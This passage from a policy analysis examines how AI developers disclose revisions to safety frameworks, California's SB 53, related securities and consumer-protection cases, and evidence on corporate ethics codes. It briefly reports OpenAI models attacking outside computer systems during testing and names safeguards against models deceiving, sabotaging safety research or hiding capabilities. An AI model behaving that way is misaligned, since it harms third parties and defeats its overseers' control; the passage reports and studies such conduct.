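Anthropic's language model, Claude, did most of the first reading. It compared the versions and proposed a code for each commitment under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Claude models coded all the rows three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No person other than Zhu coded anything independently, and every model came from Anthropic, whose own policy had more of the material changes than any other policy.

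The coders agreed well about which changes were material. The two additional models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against the final codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed much less about whether the company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

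The strict rate changed by only a few percentage points during this checking. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mostly because changes first coded as silent turned out to have been mentioned in general terms. The study's finding that companies leave most changes unclear is therefore more reliable than its estimate of how many they omit completely.

Nobody has made the same measurement elsewhere, which also limits the finding. A strict rate of 64% might be ordinary for corporate documents, and if other companies' notices resemble Blueprint's, the rate for ethics codes could be worse.

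### Companies describe weaker promises more vaguely

Of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced from an earlier commitment, 75% weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes, the share falls to about 48%. The 75% figure alone makes the changes look more alarming than they are, because companies were replacing old promises with new ones. However, a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to withhold a dangerous model.

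Zhu also counts a change as a weakening if it strengthens a code in some ways and weakens it in others. For example, Meta's 2026 revision replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for models Meta rates as high risk, which Zhu coded as mixed. Without the 54 mixed changes, the share of weakenings falls only to 70%.

A looser rule can also be better, as Anthropic's six-month testing interval may be. Some weakenings are harder to defend because they removed a number that outsiders could check. DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", though DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

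Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict definition. If changes were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 45 times. But changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people write the account of all of them. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, which supports the finding, though several revisions contained only a few strengthenings.

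Under the lenient definition the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies left out changes that weakened their codes about as often as changes that strengthened them, but described the weakening changes more vaguely when they did mention them. The gap therefore depends almost entirely on the line between "announced" and "partly announced", where the coders agreed least. The finding is plausible, but human coders need to repeat the coding before anyone relies on it heavily.

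Zhu considers two explanations. One is that the staff who write a changelog may record the changes they intended and miss the side effects, but that would not make them more likely to omit weakenings than strengthenings. The other is that organisations tend to advertise what they add and say less about what they relax. Neither requires an intention to hide anything, and Zhu does not infer one.

### Why silence did not fall after January 2026

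SB 53's duty to justify revisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the strict definition, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before that date for which companies had published accounts, compared with 67% in the five after it.

Zhu's explanation is that the law requires the wrong thing, a justification for the changes, which a company can give without identifying what it changed. Microsoft used to promise in its framework to discuss possible improvements to it every six months. In the February 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months, and the changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers can't tell from that reason that the discussions may now happen half as often. It also suggests that the annual minimum in the new rules gave Microsoft a reason to weaken a stricter voluntary promise.

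The comparison can't show whether the law had any effect. It covers only eight revisions, most of them by different companies. Only Anthropic and DeepMind made revisions both before and after the date. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The date is also an imperfect dividing line, because DeepMind's earlier revision came out in September 2025, after Google had signed the EU code. The largest revision in the later group was to a policy that its developer does not treat as its SB 53 framework.

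xAI made 44 material changes in its June 2026 revision. One replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk. If SB 53 covers xAI and these changes amount to a material modification, the company had to publish a justification, but Zhu found none.

### Anthropic's two documents

Since December 2025, Anthropic has maintained two sets of commitments: the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, and the older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

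Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. In a long post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public list of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

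Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, compared the versions themselves in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Their list of changes begins with the end of Anthropic's implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They also report that Anthropic moved a security standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry, and that it dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

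Although Anthropic's post never uses the word "pause", Zhu counted the end of the pause commitment as announced because the post's reference to "more realistic unilateral commitments" gives the general direction of the change. Even with this coding, which is generous to the company, 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent under the strict definition and 27 under the lenient one. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now appeared, in looser form, in the compliance framework.

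Anthropic published its reasons for the revision at length and kept every earlier version online, which let Williams and Freund do their comparison. They were critical at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and partly because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. Specialists with a few days could see the changes fairly well, but a customer who had relied on one commitment would have had to search for it in both documents.

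The compliance framework is harder to check, although it is the one the law covers. Its changelog has an entry for each of four versions up to July 2026. According to the March entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories" to align them with its evolving threat models. The tiers are central to the document, but the entry does not show whether Anthropic made them stricter or looser. When Zhu looked, the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that had hosted them, so readers could not find out by comparing versions either.

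SB 53 allows this because it only requires a developer to publish the current text and a justification. The EU code does better because Anthropic has signed it, so the AI Office should have an unredacted copy of each update and could make the comparison that the public can't.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic's summary of version 3.4, released in July 2026, shows the difference this would make. According to one item, Anthropic must now share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Readers can see the old rule, the new rule and the direction of the change. Another item states only that Anthropic revised its threshold for automated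 research "to better track the threat model of concern". That would probably satisfy SB 53's requirement to justify changes, but it would not satisfy Zhu's proposed requirement to list them.

The evidence that lists help is weak. Companies that published itemised changelogs had a strict rate of 61%, against 70% for those that wrote prose, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to leave less unidentified, while longer accounts did only slightly better than short ones. But when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, the relationship almost vanished. These figures show that the partial lists companies chose to write did little good. A complete list could still help, since by definition it would identify every change.

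Redlines come closest to a complete list of changes. Zhu scores them as leaving no change unannounced because they mark every edit, and tested that assumption on the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic described that version as making two minor clarifications that did not significantly change the substance, plus some style edits. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them. For those two, Anthropic never stated in writing whether the change strengthened or weakened the policy. Zhu would still accept a redline as fulfilling the duty to disclose changes, which seems too lenient if firms are also supposed to disclose whether each change strengthens or weakens the policy.

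Writing the list would take a few days of staff time, a small burden for developers large enough to need a framework under SB 53. OpenAI's changelog would have grown from 12 items to 42, and Anthropic's for version 3.0 would have had 86. The company already has both texts and knows why it made the changes, and a language model can do the first comparison, as it did for Zhu.

The bigger drawback may be that companies avoid making some revisions. Williams and Freund think safety frameworks need to evolve as models become more capable, but a company that must publish a list of 56 weakened promises might prefer to leave outdated rules in place and stop following them. The duty is meant to create some of that reluctance, since embarrassment is supposed to make promises harder to drop. But a developer can also escape the duty by promising less. If it commits only to "appropriate safeguards", it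 can change its practices by any amount without having to list anything, so the duty works much better for specific frameworks.

Companies could also comply in form only. Zhu warns of redlines that mark every edit without flagging the important ones. Version 3.1 had only fifteen altered passages, six of them editorial, so a patient reader could get through them. A redline of version 3.0 might have shown almost the whole document replaced, which may be why Anthropic did not publish one. Even when a redline exists, readers may not look at it. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on changes to an early promise. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight these changes, but the newsletter later clarified that a redline linked from the page discussed them.

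A table would be harder to abuse. It could show the old and new wording of each changed commitment side by side, with the company's reason for the change and its view of whether the commitment is now stronger or weaker. Companies would sometimes call a weakening a clarification, but readers could compare the wordings and disagree. The rule would need Zhu's six tests, or something like them, so that a company could not leave out a change by deciding that it was immaterial. It would also have to require companies to keep old versions online.

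Hollin's entry would take two sentences: "The code banned every purchase from a business owned by an officer's family. It now bans only those above $50,000." California would probably have to amend SB 53 to require such entries from AI developers. New York may not need a new statute, because its regulators might be able to add the requirement by rule.

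## When breaking a published code is unlawful

Hollin could disclose every revision of its code and still break the version in force. Suppose the finance director orders castings from her brother's foundry without telling anyone, and a newspaper finds out. Hollin's published code banned the order, but that alone doesn't give anyone a case against the company.

The fourth premise of a publication mandate is that a false promise has consequences for the firm. Section 406 adds little to those consequences. It requires companies to disclose waivers, which they seldom do, but does not make it illegal to break the code. Holding an American company to its code therefore requires some other law. Investors can sue for securities fraud, and governments can sue companies that deceive consumers. Since January 2026, California has also been able to penalise a large AI developer simply for not following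 its own framework.

### Securities fraud and puffery

An investor who sues for securities fraud must prove, among other things, that the company made a false or misleading statement, that it acted with a wrongful state of mind, and that the investor lost money as a result. The statement must also be *material*, meaning it could well affect a reasonable investor's decision to trade the shares. Puffery is not material because it is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

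The computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) strengthened its ethics code after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators used false identities to get the phone records of directors and journalists. Its chief executive and chairman, Mark Hurd, promoted the new code. He resigned in August 2010 after HP concluded that he had broken it by filing inaccurate expense reports and concealing his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued on behalf of shareholders, basing its claim on the broken code. In *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the fund had no valid claim.

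The judges reasoned that a code of ethics is aspirational. It sets out how people ought to behave and does not imply that they always will, so Hurd's misconduct did not make the code false. The SEC's rules also required HP to publish its ethics standards, and the judges did not believe a reasonable investor would buy shares because a company had obeyed a publication rule. If they had decided otherwise, almost any executive misconduct could have become securities fraud.

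This makes sense as securities law but creates a problem for laws that require publication. Investors may learn something about a company from its choice to publish a code. When every company must publish one, investors can't use publication to tell companies apart, and courts have a reason to give the code less weight.

Two years later, the federal appeals court in New York ruled similarly. The health insurer Cigna had bought HealthSpring, which sold Medicare plans, for $3.8 billion in 2012. In December 2014, Cigna published a code of ethics in which its executives wrote that "we have a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". Between April 2014 and December 2015, the agency that runs Medicare sent Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures. In January 2016, the agency stopped Cigna from enrolling Medicare customers, and over the next four days Cigna's share price fell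 from about $140 to $136.

In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) wrote for the court that Cigna's code was a "textbook example" of puffery. Cigna had also told investors in its annual reports that it had compliance policies and procedures and expected to spend significant resources on compliance. He found these statements too generic to rely on, and noted that Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about how complex the regulations were. In 2014, by contrast, the same court had sided with investors who sued the solar manufacturer JinkoSolar, which had described its pollution equipment, its clean record and its environmental teams "on duty 24 hours".

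A company that describes its safeguards in detail therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that says only that it has safeguards. The risk also depends on whether a sentence sets a rule or describes what the company does. Hollin's ban on family purchases is precise, but it is a rule about what officers should do, so by the reasoning in the HP case the finance director's order would not make it false. Hollin would be in more trouble if it had written that an accountant checks every officer's purchases when none did.

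Some companies have still faced legal trouble over their codes. The jeweller Signet wrote in its code that it made employment decisions solely on merit, was committed to a workplace free of harassment, and disciplined employees for misconduct. Shareholders alleged widespread sexual harassment by its executives. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the judge refused to dismiss the claim as puffery, and Signet tried again, citing the Cigna ruling. She refused again. *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, by Pomerantz, a firm that represents investors, quotes her as holding that Cigna "did not purport to change the well-established law regarding materiality".

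Signet later settled for $240 million, according to Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, three lawyers at Cooley. The settlement also covered claims about the company's loans to customers, so it doesn't show how much the claims about the code cost Signet. The lawyers add that other courts have let claims proceed even over aspirational boilerplate. Vague wording is still the safer choice, though a company can't be certain that it will offer protection.

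### Broken privacy policies

Consumer law has a longer record of holding companies to codes they wrote themselves, mainly because of privacy policies. California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, an early publication mandate, requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must cover certain subjects, such as what the site collects and the kinds of companies it shares data with, but the site decides what its practices will be. A site that breaks its own policy violates the Act if it does so knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53 has much the same structure.

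The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used a general federal ban on deceptive business practices to pursue companies that broke their privacy promises. It must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC can treat a general promise as a more specific claim. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly emailed almost 700 subscribers to a reminder service, many of whom took the antidepressant Prozac, and the email showed every recipient the others' addresses. Lilly had told users that it respected their privacy. The FTC treated this as a claim that Lilly had taken reasonable precautions, which it had not, and Lilly settled. Investors would probably have struggled to base a fraud case on such general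 wording.

The FTC has also acted against a company for revising its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, told customers it would not share their data with other companies, but later changed the policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. In 2004 the FTC alleged that this was unfair to customers who had signed up under the old terms. No such principle protects the readers of an ethics code or a safety framework, who have given the firm nothing in return for its promise.

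The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, which is the main weakness of its method. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 order over earlier privacy promises.

Safety frameworks fit consumer law less well than privacy policies. People give a website their data, so a promise about that data may well affect whether they use the site. Someone choosing a chatbot to draft letters probably doesn't compare developers' thresholds for biological weapons. A false statement about those thresholds may not be material to a consumer, even if it matters a great deal to the public.

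### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, relying on published safety statements. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the statement on OpenAI's website that safety is "core to our mission" and cites social media posts that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also mentions OpenAI's "Model Specifications", but as evidence that the OpenAI Foundation sets policy for the products and can therefore be sued in Florida. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

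The phrase about OpenAI's mission is roughly as vague as Cigna's code, and OpenAI could reasonably call it puffery. Florida has a better chance with the assurances to parents, because they concern a particular product and particular users, and parents might well have acted on them.

California followed in November, suing OpenAI after the company's models had attacked outside computer systems during testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had not responded to Johnson (2026) when he reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’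 summer hacking spree*.

This is close to a claim that OpenAI broke its own code, but the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because a plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on violations of other statutes. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The older laws also let the state seek a court order changing how OpenAI operates, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

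### The duty to follow a framework

In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must "comply with" its framework, and failing to do so is itself a violation. The state has to establish what the framework required and that the developer didn't do it. It doesn't have to show that anyone was misled or that investors lost money.

The Act separately bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. It does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

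The exception covers only what a developer says. If a developer sincerely and reasonably misreads its framework, skips a test and then announces that it has complied, the announcement is lawful, but the developer has still failed to comply. Its good faith might persuade a court to set a lower penalty, because the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

The penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A large developer is defined as having revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

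Suppose an AI model would earn its developer $1 million a day, and the outside testers required by the developer's framework are two weeks late. Waiting for them costs $14 million in delayed revenue. Releasing the model without the test costs at most $1 million in penalties if it counts as one violation, even if the state is certain to find out. This penalty corresponds to P2 in Coglianese and Lazer's model, the penalty for not carrying out a plan, and it is far too small to make the developer wait. A prosecutor might be able to count several violations, since the Act does not define the unit, and a public case would damage the developer's reputation. But for the penalty alone to change the decision, the state would need at least fourteen violations.

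Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. This protects developers from rivals and activists who might bring weak cases, but it also means that a breach goes unpenalized under the Act if the attorney general decides not to pursue it. In November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, since private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under that law. Whether private groups can use it to enforce a developer's framework is unsettled. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general, but also states that it does not limit remedies under other laws.

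### Employees who report a breach

The attorney general can't pursue a breach without hearing about it, and often only the developer's staff will know that the company skipped a test its framework called for. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act. Because failing to follow the framework is a violation, the employee doesn't have to show that the skipped test put anybody in danger to be protected.

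Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The Act's whistleblower protection covers few people, however. Employees qualify only if their jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the Act does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments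 narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government. An engineer outside the safety team who learns of a skipped test can still use that law, so "illusion" is too strong a word for employees. The criticism is stronger for contractors. Outside specialists hired to test a developer's models may be the first to see that it has ignored a result, but SB 53 doesn't protect them from losing their next contract if they report it.

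### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the accompanying safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, that this was the first model it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but applied the rating as a precaution.

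OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models rated High. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of these are meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards against misbehavior, and that it had therefore broken a legally binding commitment.

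The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Since GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, OpenAI concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards, and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

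OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that neither could settle the question, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

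Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, rejected the claim of ambiguity, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He accused OpenAI of departing from its plan without updating it first or admitting the departure. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, thought the episode especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

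Even on OpenAI's account, the timing looks bad. The company resolved an ambiguity in its own rule in a document it published alongside the model, when it already knew the consequences of each reading. If the explanation materially changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and justify the change. OpenAI also assumed that the model had reached the cyber threshold when it was unsure, but when it couldn't measure autonomy directly, it accepted tests that suggested the model fell short. Accepting those tests may have been reasonable on the evidence, but it also let the release go ahead without the disputed safeguards.

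One argument in OpenAI's favor is that if a cautious rating exposes a company to a lawsuit, the company has a reason to be less cautious next time. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, so it could have rated the model below High, and the disputed clause would not have applied on anyone's reading.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to interpret an unclear framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which here would favour the Midas Project. But courts are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule that a reasonable person could have read differently, which would favour OpenAI. If courts take the second approach, developers will have another reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

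### Allegations without a ruling

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its formal investigation of OpenAI, which began in August, concerned the July attack. But the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

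In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, about a more precise promise. In May OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

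OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish evaluations, the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI will find this allegation harder to answer with an argument about wording. If it didn't assign the tiers, it broke its framework as Forlini describes it, and even if it did, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessments and their results when it released each model. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as a violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the twelve missing tiers.

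The May document may also have changed what the law covers. The February dispute concerned the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has one document written for regulators and another that guides much of its safety work. If OpenAI departed from the second, that might not count as failing to comply with a framework under SB 53, though the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to what OpenAI says about that document.

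### Developers with public shareholders

A listed AI developer is subject to both SB 53 and securities law. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been subject to both since SB 53 took effect. Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026, when it sold shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

The two laws can reinforce each other. An ethics code mostly contains rules, which the court in the HP case treated as aspirations. The transparency report that SB 53 requires for each new model contains statements of fact, including which assessments the developer carried out under its framework and the results. These statements are closer to JinkoSolar's account of its environmental teams than to Cigna's praise of integrity. If one is false and the share price falls when the truth comes out, investors have some of the elements of a securities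 fraud claim.

The sums could also be much larger. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion costs its shareholders $10 billion, ten thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Investors would still have to prove that the company acted with a wrongful state of mind and that the false statement caused their loss, though those who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the offering documents without proving intent. Securities law may therefore give listed developers much of the financial deterrent that SB 53 lacks, but it protects shareholders, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

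### One promise in two versions

Suppose a listed developer publishes a safety framework and repeats its main points to investors and customers. The framework might contain either of these sentences:

- We take appropriate steps to assess biological risks before releasing a model.
- An independent laboratory tests every model for biological risks before we release it.

The developer then releases a model that its own staff tested for one afternoon and that no independent laboratory has seen.

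| | "Appropriate steps" | "An independent laboratory" |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | Probably puffery | A false statement of fact, though investors must also prove materiality, intent and loss |
| Consumer deception | Hard to prove false | Easy to prove false, but perhaps irrelevant to consumers' choices |
| SB 53 | The state must prove that an afternoon of testing was not appropriate | The state must prove that no laboratory tested the model |

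The precise sentence exposes the developer to more risk under all three laws, even though the developer's conduct is the same in both cases and the precise sentence gives the public far more information. The law firm Dorsey (2019) observed that the Cigna ruling in effect gives companies guidance on describing their compliance policies, and pointed to the court's approval of language that suggests caution. A lawyer who follows that advice will replace the second sentence with something like the first.

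Vague wording protects a developer only up to a point. The FTC might read "appropriate steps" as a claim that the developer took reasonable precautions, as it did with Eli Lilly's promise. California could argue that a framework full of such phrases does not contain the protocols that SB 53 requires. Large customers may also insist on more definite commitments before they buy. But the first two arguments matter only if an official chooses to bring a difficult case, while the developer's lawyers can quickly remove a risky sentence.

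A legislature could reduce the penalty for breaking a precise promise if the developer reports the breach within a few days. That would encourage developers to report breaches but not to make precise promises, because a developer that promised only "appropriate steps" would still have nothing to report and probably no penalty to pay. The legislature would also have to prohibit vague promises, as New York's abandoned clause on checkable protocols would have done.

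## Whether publication changed how firms behave

A developer's promise of independent testing helps the public only if it leads the developer to run tests it would otherwise have skipped. The case for requiring a firm to publish its code depends on someone reading the code and acting on it, and on the firm behaving better as a result.

### Why good evidence is scarce

In an ideal experiment, researchers would require a random half of a few hundred similar companies to publish their codes, then compare the two halves some years later. If Hollin had to publish its ban on family purchases, a rival valve maker did not, and only Hollin's officers stopped buying from relatives, the duty to publish would be the likely cause.

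Researchers had no similar comparison group for Section 406 because the rule applied to public companies from the same date, as the law firm Perkins Coie (2003) told its clients. The SEC also adopted it alongside a rule on financial experts in audit committees, in one of several releases that carried out the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If company accounts became more honest after 2003, any of these changes might be the reason.

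Most large companies already had a code. *Ensuring Ethical Effectiveness* (Journal of Accountancy, 2003) put the share at about 95% of the Fortune 1000. For those companies, Sarbanes-Oxley changed what they disclosed more than whether they had a code.

Researchers have mostly compared companies that have good codes with companies that have poor codes or none. These comparisons can mislead, because well-run companies may simply write better codes. In *Characteristics and financial performance of no-ethics-code firms*, Persons compared 94 companies that had no written code for their top officers with 94 that had one, matched by country and industry, and found that the companies without codes performed worse financially. Lacking a code might have hurt them, but it seems more likely that companies in trouble neglected several things at once.

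### Ethics codes and corrected accounts

*Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers* (2018) came closest to testing whether the rule changed conduct. Ahluwalia, Ferrell and colleagues recorded which companies had a financial code of ethics in 2005 and checked again in 2011. They measured conduct by restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They concluded that adopting such a code improves the integrity of financial reporting.

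The study sampled 176 Fortune 500 companies. Three of the researchers later explained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Being Ethical Pay for Firms?* that it compared companies that had written a customised code for their senior financial officers after the Act with companies that used an older generic code or had none. Belmont University's *Belmont Business Ethics Professors Validate Effectiveness of Sarbanes-Oxley 406* reports that companies with customised codes caught misreporting earlier and then made significantly fewer restatements. Neither the university's announcement nor the study's abstract gives the size of the effect.

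The design cannot show that customised codes caused restatements to fall. Companies chose whether to write one, and a company that takes the trouble may also hire better accountants. Restatements were also falling among companies generally. *New Academic Study Shows Substantial Decline in Financial Restatements* (Center for Audit Quality, 2014) summarises a study by Susan Scholz of the University of Kansas, which found that restatements peaked at 1,784 in 2006, soon after companies began reporting on their internal controls under a different section of the Act. That general decline could explain a drop among the companies with customised codes, but not a steeper drop than the other companies had.

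Restatements are also an awkward measure of honesty, because a company that starts checking its books more carefully will find old errors and restate more often at first, while one that never checks will restate nothing. Ahluwalia and colleagues allow for this, since they think the codes led managers to examine past accounts and then to make fewer mistakes. But on that account, almost any pattern of restatements over time could be read as improvement.

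Even if customised codes improve accounts, the study offers little support for Section 406. All 176 companies were subject to the rule. In 2005, 67 had a specific code for financial officers, and by the end of the study only 77 did. Years after the law took effect, most of these very large companies still had a generic code or none. The comparison tests whether specific content in a code matters, but the duty to publish seems to have added few codes of that kind, so Belmont University's word "validate" is hard to accept.

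The follow-up work reports much larger benefits, large enough to raise doubts. In the three years after 2005, the companies with customised codes were 25% more profitable than the others and worth nearly 10% more by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. A few pages of rules for accountants seem unlikely to have raised profits by a quarter within three years. More likely, these companies were already better run. The blog post also states that they paid up to 16.3 cents less in audit fees per dollar of assets. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in assets would save $1.6 billion a year on its audit, so the units are presumably wrong.

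Research on ethics codes more generally has not settled the question. In *Living up to your codes?*, Duong, Fasan and Gotti cite a 2008 review of 79 studies, of which 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found none, and most of the rest had mixed results. They suspected that the results differed because the studies measured whether firms had codes, not how good the codes were. Using ratings of S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2012, they found that companies with better codes had a lower cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding the shares.

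The result held up under several methods of ruling out reverse causation. But the rating is based on more than the text of the code. Companies also score higher for training, monitoring, and matching their conduct on corruption and human rights to their words. A high score therefore partly reflects good behaviour, and investors may be responding to that behaviour. The finding fits the idea that a code works when a company puts effort into it, but no publication mandate requires that effort.

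### Companies that explain themselves well

Comply-or-explain codes give researchers more to study, because companies differ in how well they justify departing from the code. If good explanations reflect careful thought, the companies that write them should perform better than those that write "unnecessary at present".

Arcot and Valentina Bruno tested this in a chapter of Arcot's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Corporate Finance* (2007), using the same 245 British companies whose explanations Arcot and colleagues had graded. For each of eight provisions, a company got five points for complying or for giving a genuine, specific reason for departing, fewer for a weaker explanation, and none for giving no reason. A company could therefore reach the maximum of 40 without complying fully. Arcot and Bruno then compared each company's return on assets (operating profit divided by assets) in the following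 year with that of others in its industry.

Compliance alone did not predict profits, but the score that credited good explanations did so modestly. A typical difference between companies on that score was associated with a difference of 0.7 percentage points in return on assets. On average, the companies' return on assets was 4.9 points above that of their industry.

The results for particular groups were more striking:

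- Companies that departed from the code and gave genuine reasons every time earned 2.6 points more than all the others.
- Companies that gave no reason, or an uninformative one, for at least one departure earned 1.3 points less than the rest.
- Companies that switched to full compliance during the period earned 2.2 points less than companies whose status did not change.

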